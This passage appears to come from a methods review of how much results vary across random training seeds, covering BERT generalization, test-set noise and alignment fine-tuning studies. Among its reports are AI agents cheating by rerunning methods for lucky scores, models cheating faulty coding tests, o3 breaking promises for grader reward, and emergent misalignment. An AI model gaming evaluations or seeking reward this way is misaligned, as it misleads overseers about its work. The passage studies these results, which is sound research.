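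A model can do well on that collection by taking a shortcut and assuming that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would give 50%.

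By the formula from the previous section, the intraclass correlation is 0.17²/(0.19 × 0.81), or about 0.19. Therefore, no matter how many swapped pairs one of these models is tested on, it provides only about as much information about the recipe's average as five independent answers. A researcher who had trained only one model might have concluded either that fine-tuned BERT can't tell subjects from objects at all or that it usually can.

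The runs didn't always differ on unfamiliar sentences. Every model scored between 0% and 4% on passives, making errors such as inferring "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers". In at least 24 of the 30 constructions tested, the standard deviation across runs was below 10 points. The same runs can therefore agree closely on one behaviour and vary widely on another.

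McCoy and colleagues suggested that the training problem has many solutions that training favors equally, so which one a run reaches is essentially arbitrary. They proposed reducing the variation between runs by using models with stronger built-in biases toward certain solutions, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, later asked whether the same 100 models had settled in the same region of the loss surface. Each point on this surface is a set of weights, and its height is the model's error. Training moves downhill, and a basin is a valley where it can end. To see whether two models share a basin, one can blend their weights in different proportions and measure the error of each blend. If the error rises partway between the two models, a ridge separates them.

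Juneja and colleagues found two main groups of models, separated by ridges. Models in the larger group took some account of sentence structure, while those in the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. In a related task, recognizing duplicate questions, models near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it as training continued, and only some near the boundary switched groups, so longer training would probably not have brought all the runs into one group.

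The basins explain only part of the spread, because accuracy also varies within each group. The groups differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy too, so the two kinds of solution may not have been equally good. Juneja and colleagues contrast their results with work on image classifiers, where runs mostly seem to reach a single basin.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network the runs diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst models on the shortcut test and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joins in roughly the first three-quarters of the network barely reduced accuracy. Later joins reduced it substantially, but only when they combined one of the best models with one of the worst. The runs had apparently learned similar early processing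 and differed mainly in how the last layers used it.

Two basins would also be a problem for the t-tests in the previous section, because rates that fall into two clusters aren't normally distributed.

### How much of the spread is test-set noise?

Jordan argued that ordinary training runs differ much less than their test scores suggest. In the main experiment, Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. These runs had done well on particular images by chance and had not produced better models.

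Each network gets some borderline images right by chance. If success on one image says nothing about success on the next, these chance results would cancel out over an unlimited test set, but with 10,000 images some of the luck remains. Jordan estimates its size and subtracts it:

True variance = n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

Here V is the variance of the test score across runs, n is the number of test items, and eᵢ is the share of runs that get item i wrong. For CIFAR-10, chance on individual images would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The estimated true standard deviation is 0.033 points.

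This noise resembles the run-by-prompt variance in the previous section, and it counts as noise only when the claim is about test items in general.

Jordan's result also helps explain when it is safe to compare two single runs. Dietterich recommended McNemar's test, which uses the items on which two models disagree, for cases where training randomness matters little. If the runs' errors are independent from item to item, those disagreements reflect the chance differences between runs, and the test works about as intended. The test becomes unreliable when chance makes one whole run better or worse than another.

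Fine-tuning can produce that kind of difference. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, and got very different results:

| Model | Observed standard deviation (points) | Estimated true standard deviation (points) | True share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Picking the best of several BERT-base runs would mostly select for luck on the validation set, while picking the best BERT-large run would yield a better model. BERT-large was already known to be unstable during fine-tuning, and earlier researchers had suggested a gentler learning rate and longer training to stabilize it.

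Such details can change the true variance without changing the observed variance much. When Jordan doubled the learning rate of the image classifier from 0.5 to 1.0, the observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance rose about fivefold. A between-run variance taken from a similar recipe with a different learning rate could therefore be badly wrong.

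The other exception is distribution shift, where the test data differ in kind from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and estimated the true standard deviation on five test sets:

| Test set | Estimated true standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet validation images | 0.034 |
| A newer set meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
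| Everyday objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 |
| Sketches | 0.257 |

The true spread between runs was over seven times as large on sketches as on ordinary images, though still only a quarter of a point. Jordan doesn't know why the spread grows. A run's score on one test set was also nearly unrelated to its score on another, except for the two sets that contain sketches. A run that looks typical on one unfamiliar test may therefore be unusual on another.

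These results fit well with those of McCoy and colleagues. On average, two of the BERT models disagreed on 6.9% of the 9,815 familiar sentence pairs. If their errors were independent, that much disagreement would put the best and worst of 100 runs up to about 0.9 points apart. The actual gap was 1.2 points, so test-set noise could account for most of it. Test-set noise can't explain the range of 66 points on the swapped pairs. It also can't explain the spread on D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated images, where it could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, compared with the 2.4 they observed.

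### Fine-tuning results from 2025 and 2026

The spread between seeds can also vary greatly from task to task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points for recognizing duplicate questions and 18.2 points for one version of a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The exact figures deserve some caution, because two of the reported results conflict. Zhou and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 90% on one task, so two runs must on average both be right on at least 80% of the items, but they report that both were right on only 52%.

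Hoque and Hossain's study shows how a trend can appear in a single seed. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to pick the one true statement out of three about an image, using four amounts of training data. With their original seed, more data seemed to help up to a point. When they repeated all four sizes with three new seeds, the trend disappeared:

| Training examples | Error rate, original seed | Average error rate, three new seeds |
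|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 4.07% |

The original seed's 95% interval had excluded zero for the first step, from 2,000 to 2,348 examples. Hoque and Hossain conclude that an interval calculated over test items can't show whether a result will hold with a new seed.

That is correct in general, but their own runs look more like Jordan's stable case. Two runs that differed only in seed gave different answers to between 16 and 32 of the 1,000 test items. Independent differences at that rate would produce a standard deviation between runs of about 0.35 points, and the observed one, over all 16 runs, is about 0.37, so there is little sign that any seed produced a better model overall. The apparent trend probably owes more to an unlucky first run and the number of comparisons than to the added data. Even the gap between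 2,000 and 2,600 examples was no longer significant after Hoque and Hossain corrected for all the pairs of systems they compared. They acknowledge that three seeds per size could still miss a small benefit from more data.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found much larger differences. They trained adapters for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to make it reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing datasets and recipes, they retrained one configuration with two new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change they had tested.

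Test-set noise is unlikely to be the main cause. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points, a standard error of about 1.7, but the standard deviation between runs was 4.4. The bad run also left out the required final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and its logic score was about 20 points lower.

Comparing a range across three runs with a difference between two is slightly unfair, since three runs have more chances to include an extreme. It is better to calculate how often two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least 6.3 points, the larger of the two effects used in their sample-size calculations. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, this would happen 31% of the time, so their warning against interpreting single-run differences seems justified.

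Their estimates of how many seeds they would need are much shakier. They calculate that 90% power would take about 11 seeds per arm for the 6.3-point effect and about 40 for a 3.2-point effect. Both figures treat 4.4 as the known standard deviation, although the 95% interval from three runs is 2.3 to 27.7. Putting the ends of that interval into the same formula gives:

| Standard deviation between runs (points) | Seeds per arm for a 6.3-point effect | Seeds per arm for a 3.2-point effect |
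|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 3 | 11 |
| 4.4 | 11 | 40 |
| 27.7 | 406 | 1,574 |

The formula also omits the t correction, which would raise the 3 in the first row to about 5. More seriously, it assumes normally distributed scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the low score looks like an occasional failure. In that case we should estimate the failure rate, and one failure in three runs is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 91%. Showing that a new recipe had halved the rate from one in three to one in six would take roughly 100 runs per arm, even at 80% power.

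The same uncertainty affects their null results. They say that data selection "does nothing" because training on the examples that a formula scored highest for reasoning structure beat training on a random subset of the same size by only half a point. If that comparison rests on one run of each, as it seems to, a standard deviation of 4.4 would be consistent with a true difference of up to 12 points in either direction. One recipe effect did hold up, a 6.9-point difference involving a second phase of training. They estimated it from 15 separately trained models, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0008.

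Kirouane and Petrocheilos contrast the unstable accuracy with two behaviours that they describe as stable across seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. Length varied slightly more than accuracy in relative terms (about 7% compared with 6%), but this variation was trivial next to the effect of fine-tuning, which had cut the length from about 1,000 words.

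Some methods seem to vary more between runs than others. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems, using three seeds. When they kept only the solutions that matched the known answer, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed. When they kept those that matched the majority vote among the model's own answers, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. Each score averaged 128 samples per problem, so sampling error can explain little of the difference between seeds. The majority-vote results possibly vary more because a model learning from its own votes can reinforce its early mistakes.

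Seeds can also change only the timing of an outcome. Xu and colleagues used the majority vote as the reward for reinforcement learning in three further runs, with the same problems in the same order. All three models ended up repeating themselves endlessly, but one collapsed after the first update, one after the second and one after the third. Stopping the experiment after one update would have shown a collapse in only one of the three runs.

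## Seed-to-seed variation measured in alignment fine-tuning

Most of the spreads in the previous section are in accuracy. Fewer researchers have reported how much misalignment, refusals or reward hacking vary between runs, and many who train several seeds publish only an average. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the mean, which is a better estimate than a single run but doesn't show how much the results varied between seeds.

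### Twelve open models, two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein judged more than a million answers, but their comparison of open models on insecure code uses 23 pairs of runs. For each of twelve models, they trained an insecure-code copy and a secure-code copy with seed 100, then did the same with seed 200. One of the 24 results is missing. They subtracted the insecure copy's average alignment score from the secure copy's, so a positive gap means insecure code did more harm. They tested each gap with Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances, using answers as the units.

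The table gives each gap in points out of ten, with its p-value. The last column gives an approximate p-value for the difference between the two seeds, calculated from their published figures.

| Model | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Difference between seeds | p for that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (<0.001) | +4.42 (<0.001) | 1.36 | Unknown |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (<0.001) | +1.21 (<0.001) | 0.19 | Unknown |
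| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (0.051) | +2.06 (<0.001) | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (0.205) | +2.29 (0.010) | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (0.192) | +1.00 (<0.001) | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) | 0.70 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 (0.287) | +0.18 (0.387) | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | +0.29 (0.289) | +0.24 (0.376) | 0.05 | 0.90 |
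| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 (0.274) | +0.28 (0.265) | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.11 (0.732) | +0.35 (0.299) | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 (0.151) | −0.48 (0.653) | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07 (0.853) | Missing | | |

Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment consistent in a model if the gap is significant with both seeds. Two models meet that standard, and three show a significant gap with only one seed. They write that six models never showed the effect, but their summary table includes a seventh, Llama-3.1-8B, which has a result for only one seed. One of the six is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose insecure-code copy was significantly *better* aligned than its secure-code copy with seed 200.

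### Significant with one seed only

A gap that is significant with one seed but not with the other doesn't show that the seeds differ. If a model's true gap is the same with both seeds and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it, only one of the two results will be significant half the time.

The right test compares the two gaps directly. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 with a p-value of 0.205, which implies a standard error of about 1.06. Its other gap was 2.29 with a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of 0.89. The difference between the gaps is 0.95, with a standard error of √(1.06² + 0.89²) = 1.38, so it could easily be due to chance. Answers are the correct units here because the question is whether these particular runs differ.

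By this test, none of the three "inconsistent" models clearly differs between seeds. For two of them, one p-value is reported only as below 0.001, so the calculation uses the other seed's standard error. The strongest evidence of a difference is for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein count among the models without the effect. Its p-value of 0.005 stays just below 0.05 after correction for the nine comparisons in the table. The largest difference, 1.36 points, is in DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two "consistent" models. Its p-values are too small to work out the standard errors, so it's unclear whether sampling chance could explain the difference.

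Some of these tests must have used far fewer than the planned 720 answers per model. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation can't be much above 5, so 720 answers per arm would give a standard error of at most 0.26. A standard error of 1.06 means that at least one arm had fewer than about 50 usable answers. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded samples labelled "CODE", presumably cases where the model wrote code instead of finishing the sentence.

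The three models with a significant gap on only one seed all appear, from their names, to be pretrained models without instruction tuning. Such models may switch to writing code more often, leaving fewer answers to score, so the "inconsistent" label could partly reflect noisy measurement. Some of the null results are also weak. For example, GPT-OSS-20B has a standard error of about 1 point with either seed, and its 95% interval for seed 200 runs from −2.6 to +1.6.

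### What two seeds reveal about the spread

Two runs leave one degree of freedom for estimating the between-run standard deviation, so the 95% interval extends from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. For the gap in Llama-3.1-70B, the estimate is 0.76 points and the interval is 0.34 to 24 points, on a ten-point scale.

Pooling the eleven models that have two seeds each gives a standard deviation of 0.53 points, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.90. This figure includes sampling error and assumes that every model varies equally. Seven of the models have exact p-values for both seeds, and sampling error alone could account for their differences taken together (p ≈ 0.12). The data are therefore consistent both with seeds hardly mattering for most models and with seeds routinely moving the gap by half a point.

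Two seeds are also too few to test the effect of insecure code on one model with runs as the units. If each seed's pair of runs counts as one observation, DeepSeek-V3.1's average gap of 3.74 points has a p-value of 0.11, and Qwen3-235B's average gap of 1.12 points has a p-value of 0.054. The DeepSeek-V3.1 result is not evidence that the effect is absent, because with one degree of freedom, t must exceed 12.7 to be significant at the 5% level. A third seed would lower that threshold to 4.3.

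In all five models in the table with a significant positive gap, seed 200 gave the larger gap. If the seed fixed the same order of examples for every model, that order might have been slightly more harmful for all of them. All five models would favor the same seed by chance about 6% of the time, and the pattern was noticed only after the results were in, so it is at most a hint. If it is real, the eleven models don't provide eleven independent measurements of seed-to-seed variation, because they all share the same two seeds.

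### When misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein propose early stopping as a defence. They define the safe checkpoint as the last one at which the insecure and secure copies don't differ significantly. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with seed 100, when the model had learned 96.6% of the coding task, but step 12 with seed 200, when it had learned 75.1%. A developer who chose step 24 based on the seed 100 run and then used it for the seed 200 run would have released a significantly misaligned model.

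The effect's timing and final size seem to vary separately. Qwen3-235B's two runs ended with nearly the same gap despite their different timing. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe checkpoint was step 8 with both seeds, but its final gaps differed by 1.36 points.

Part of the 12-step difference may be noise, because "safe" here only means that a test did not reach significance. A few unlucky answers can move a p-value across 0.05, and a larger sample would tend to make the last safe checkpoint earlier. An equivalence test would be better for deciding which checkpoints are safe.

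Seeds made a bigger difference on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into repeating common misconceptions. In most affected runs, the model learned to write insecure code well before it became less truthful. In two runs, the model had learned little or none of the coding task by the last safe checkpoint. The table sets them beside the same models' runs with the other seed:

| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Share of coding task learned by then |
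|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100 | 20 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 12 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 32 | 93.2% |

Schreiber and Goldstein describe these as two patterns of learning, one in which the model solves the task first and one in which it generalizes first. Each of the two models switched patterns when the seed changed. With only one seed, researchers could naturally have treated the pattern as a property of the model. As with the alignment gaps, though, these steps depend on a significance threshold.

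### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples can make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested how repeatable that finding is in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general-purpose instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, for five epochs (passes through the data). They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. Including further runs on answers Llama had written itself, this produced 150 checkpoints.

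Each model then responded to 440 unsafe requests, such as requests for help with crimes, and its harmfulness score was the share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially for every combination of model and dataset, and more epochs either raised it further or left it level. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported for these two small models.

The size of the seed-to-seed variation is less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs scored from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Fraser and colleagues point out that this spread combines randomness in training with randomness in the answers, which they sampled at temperature 0.7. With one answer to each of 440 requests, the standard error from sampling is at most 2 points. The scores of five equally harmful models would then typically span up to 4.6 points, and a span of 9 would occur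 about 1% of the time. But this was the widest spread among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so it overstates the usual spread and isn't enough on its own to show that the seed affected harmfulness.

Variation across seeds still matters for smaller differences. On average, Llama gave more harmful answers at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run might have concluded the opposite. Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage than training it on the human-written ones, and that difference was large enough to be clear despite the variation.

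Fraser and colleagues also trained five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca. The copies were safer than the original on average, but their safety varied widely. OpenAI's fine-tuning service appears to run its own safety checks, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning itself. Each run cost only $17.42. They ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models. Repeated runs do seem more valuable for testing whether one defence works better than another, since the expected difference may be only a few points.

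### Repeat runs that agree

Other researchers have repeated runs and found little variation. One example is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). A reward-seeking model does what it thinks its grader will reward rather than what its users or developers want. The researchers measured this behavior by changing a model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise.

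A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model broke its promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had read the opposite. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Each rate comes from about 300 answers by one fine-tuned copy, so the intervals reflect only variation among that copy's answers.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, in five separate runs to check how much a single fine-tune can be trusted. Each run used a different random selection from the same pool of documents about a choice between two styles of Python code. The share of answers in the expected style ranged from 82% to 88% at an intermediate checkpoint and from 82% to 86% at the end.

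These ranges are about as narrow as sampling error alone would produce. With 200 to 245 usable answers per run, five identical models would typically show a range of about 5.6 points. The best estimate of the between-run standard deviation is therefore close to zero, although five runs can't rule out a value of about 4 points at the final checkpoint.

Any two of the five selections shared 81% to 84% of their documents, so Højmark and colleagues call the spread a lower bound on what independent selections would give. They tested only one setting on one model, with an earlier version of their training recipe. They had picked a setting whose results had been unusually sensitive to the balance of documents in earlier work, so it may be closer to a worst case than a typical one.

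Whether this check is reassuring enough depends on the result. Chance variation between two single fine-tunes could explain the 78-point difference in the late checkpoint only if the between-run standard deviation were around 28 points. A standard deviation of 6 points would put the 16-point difference in the early checkpoint in doubt. The claim that reward-seeking grew during o3's training compares the two differences, and a standard deviation of about 16 points would undermine it.

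Højmark and colleagues have more data for coding style. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, covering three style choices and six pairs of authorities. The result for each pair of authorities at each checkpoint therefore rests on six fine-tunes, so one lucky run has less influence. But, as they acknowledge, all four checkpoints come from a single reinforcement learning run, and another run might not have made the model more reward-seeking.

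Fine-tuning runs with different seeds also seem to change similar things inside a model. After analysing a single fine-tune on bad medical advice, one researcher repeated it with three seeds each for a Llama and a Qwen model. The analysis ranked features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept, by how much fine-tuning had changed them. Of the top 200 features for each seed, 145 appeared on all three lists for Llama and 158 for Qwen. If the lists had been drawn at random from as few as 10,000 features, probably no feature would have appeared on all three.

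In Llama, all ten features that the researcher had linked to misalignment were among the 200 most changed features with each of the three seeds. In Qwen, nine of the ten were in the top 200 with at least two seeds, but only five with all three. The cut-off partly explains this, since a small difference can move a feature from 195th to 205th place. Of the 100 most changed features with one seed, 93% to 100% were in the top 200 with the others. This is good evidence that runs of the same recipe with different seeds affect the same parts of a model. It doesn't show that the features are specific to misalignment, because harmless fine-tuning might also change many of them.

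Two further results suggest that emergent misalignment is stable across training runs. Soligo and colleagues sampled 400 answers per training seed and found emergent misalignment in every model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, researchers varied the learning schedule to try to push training towards a different solution, but found no convincing case of a model that fit the narrow training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. The copies of BERT described earlier, by contrast, split into groups with different strategies. Perhaps strongly harmful data leave fewer solutions that fit well, so different seeds lead to similar results, but a search over schedules covers only some of the possibilities.

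### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Because the model learns from its own random attempts, one would expect runs to diverge more easily.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way can become misaligned more broadly. They tried to prevent this broader misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that present such cheating as acceptable. They then did four reinforcement learning runs from the document-trained model and five from the original.

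The documents seem to have increased misalignment. The four runs trained with them had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five trained without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The error bars in the main chart are based on answers pooled across runs, so they don't show how much the runs vary. But Jose and Stastny also report the result of every run and test the difference with runs as the units. If the documents had no effect, the document-trained runs would have the four highest scores only once in 126 times (p = 0.008), which is the smallest p-value this test can give with nine runs divided this way.

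This is one of the better run-level tests in the field, and it supports a claim about reinforcement learning from these two starting models. The wider claim, that training on such documents amplifies misalignment, has less support because all four runs appear to start from a single document-trained model, so any chance effect of that earlier training would affect them all. Repeating the document training with a few seeds, even with one reinforcement learning run each, would test the wider claim better.

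Some of Jose and Stastny's runs never learned to cheat, and these didn't become more misaligned. Averaging the cheating runs separately makes sense for studying the effects of cheating, but a developer who wants to know the recipe's overall effect would need to include the others.

*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a cleaner example of seeds that contradict each other. It trained a model with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. It then measured a "dependence gap", which is meant to show how much the model's actions depend on its stated reasoning.

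| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 | 0.091 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 | 0.024 |

Each of the six gaps was statistically significant when tested within its own run. A researcher who trained only seed 2 with each reward would have found significant effects in opposite directions, and might well have concluded that rewarding accuracy makes a model act against its reasoning. When runs are the units of analysis, the two rewards don't differ significantly (p ≈ 0.37). The accuracy reward also looks less stable, but three runs per reward aren't enough to establish that.

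### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some preference, such as a preference for cats, generates sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes picks up the preference. The dataset is a random sample from the teacher, so the seed used to generate it can affect the result as much as the seed used in training.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strength of subliminal learning depends much more on the data-generation seed than on the training seed. Nief and colleagues therefore generated six datasets of 10,000 examples for each main setting. A study that only repeated the training on one dataset would get similar results each time and miss most of the variation. They sample 100 answers to each of 50 prompts from every student, but correctly treat the dataset as the unit of replication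 when calculating error bands. The bands use the usual multiplier of 1.96, but they should be about 30% wider because there are only six values.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compares eleven small models, each pretrained separately. For each model, the researchers averaged the results of fifteen students, from five teacher recipes with three student seeds each. Across the eleven averages, a preference for dogs passed on more strongly where the teacher's first number was more predictable (a rank correlation of −0.77). Using fifteen students makes each average more precise, but the correlation is still based on eleven points.

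Pretraining seeds may matter a good deal. In a small experiment with five copies of another model that differed only in pretraining seed, just two were good at both passing on and picking up an interest in entertainment.

A null result with several seeds can also be specific to the recipe. Earlier researchers had reported that a preference for kangaroos doesn't transfer, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a recipe with a rank-1 adapter and a tuned learning rate in which the preference transferred with both seeds. The researchers picked the learning rate that gave the most transfer, which probably inflates the size of the effect. This choice is unlikely to explain the transfer itself, since the leopard runs were tuned similarly and stayed close to the untrained model.

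### Automated researchers and lucky scores

AI agents can now run many training experiments, which makes it easy to pick a method that did best by luck. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 propose and test ways to reduce problems such as deception in small models. For each problem, the best of the agents' roughly 150 methods beat the best of the human experts' ideas, which were run with three seeds each.

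Chen and colleagues say that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be above the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise in a single score. The best of four human ideas, each averaged over three seeds, would be only about 0.6 above it, so the comparison favours the agents by about two standard deviations. Retraining the winning method with new seeds would remove this bias. Chen and colleagues ran a related test by applying the selected methods to larger models, where the gains persisted.

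Some agents discovered that they could exploit this variation. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 cases, a rerun, reached the top three in its category. Averaging all the scores for a given method would remove the incentive to rerun it for a better score.

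Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered. Without a forum for sharing results, the agents' score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, and without a literature review it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each condition once and describe the results as suggestive. If the 23.3% and 29.4% scores both come from the complete system under the same conditions, two runs of that system differed by 6.1 points, about the same as the 6.2-point drop after removing the forum.

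### When the spread is large

| Study | Runs compared | Measurements per run | Spread between runs | Units of the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 2 seeds for each of 11 models | Up to 720 answers per arm | 0.04 to 1.36 points out of 10 | Answers |
| Fraser and colleagues | 5 per setting | 440 answers | Up to 9 percentage points | Ranges across runs, no test |
| Højmark and colleagues | 5 in one setting | 200 to 245 answers | 4 to 6 percentage points | Answers |
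| Feature check in Llama and Qwen | 3 per model | 200 most changed features | 145 and 158 features shared by all three | None |
| Jose and Stastny | 4 and 5 | 10 scores, averaged | 0.18 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Runs |
| *Why2Speak* | 3 per reward | One dependence gap | 0.18 and 0.05, with one change of sign | Runs and answers |
| Nief and colleagues | 6 datasets per setting | 5,000 answers | Mostly due to the dataset | Datasets |

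Runs seem to disagree most when the outcome depends on a threshold. A small difference between runs can change whether a gap is significant, whether a checkpoint counts as safe, or whether a model is judged to have learned to cheat by the end of training. Misalignment can also rise steeply over a few dozen steps, so two runs on the same path can look very different at a fixed step if one is slightly ahead. Researchers can check for this by plotting the whole curve for each seed.

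Even ordinary variation between seeds can change the conclusion about a weak effect. A few percentage points can reverse the ranking of two defences that differ by 3 points, though they don't matter when comparing 87% with 9%. Effects close to zero can change sign between seeds, as they did for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and for the accuracy reward in *Why2Speak*.

Some models may also vary more than others. The larger differences in Schreiber and Goldstein's table tend to involve models without instruction training, and Fraser and colleagues' widest range came from the smaller of their two open models. Both patterns are uncertain because a standard deviation estimated from two to five runs is very imprecise. An 80% chance of detecting that one model varies twice as much as another would require about 18 runs of each, and none of these studies trained more than six per setting.

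## Generalizing beyond the seed: datasets, prompts and base models

Even eighteen runs of one model would usually share a dataset, a list of questions and a base model, so their average describes only that combination. The claim "Training on insecure code causes broad misalignment" also covers code that wasn't in the dataset, questions that weren't on the list and models that nobody fine-tuned. Running more seeds provides no evidence about any of these.

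### Fixed, random and constant factors

Hermann, Hu and Mozer, in *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a 2024 conference tutorial, sort the variables in an experiment by what the researcher wants to conclude about them:

- A fixed factor has a few specific values that the researcher wants to compare, such as harmful and harmless training data.
- A random factor has values drawn from a large set, and the researcher wants the conclusion to hold for values that weren't drawn. Seeds are the obvious example.
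- A constant factor stays the same throughout, and the researcher draws no conclusions about its other values.

The same variable can be a constant or a random factor, depending on the claim. The original file of 6,000 insecure coding examples is a constant if the claim is about that file, but a single draw from a random factor if the claim is about insecure code in general. Fine-tuning studies often use one dataset but state their conclusions as if they had sampled many.

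A random factor, such as the dataset, affects the standard error in the same way as runs do. Adding seeds doesn't average out differences between datasets, and a study with one dataset can't estimate how large those differences are.

Changing two factors together makes it impossible to tell which one caused a difference. Hermann and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning Llama 3 on one dataset and Mistral on another.

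### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists had this problem with words. Suppose an experimenter times 50 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. A test that treats only people as a random factor shows whether new people would read these nouns faster than these verbs. The experimenter wants to say that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, but these 20 nouns may happen to be easy. Testing 5,000 people on the same words would increase confidence in the result without ruling out that explanation.

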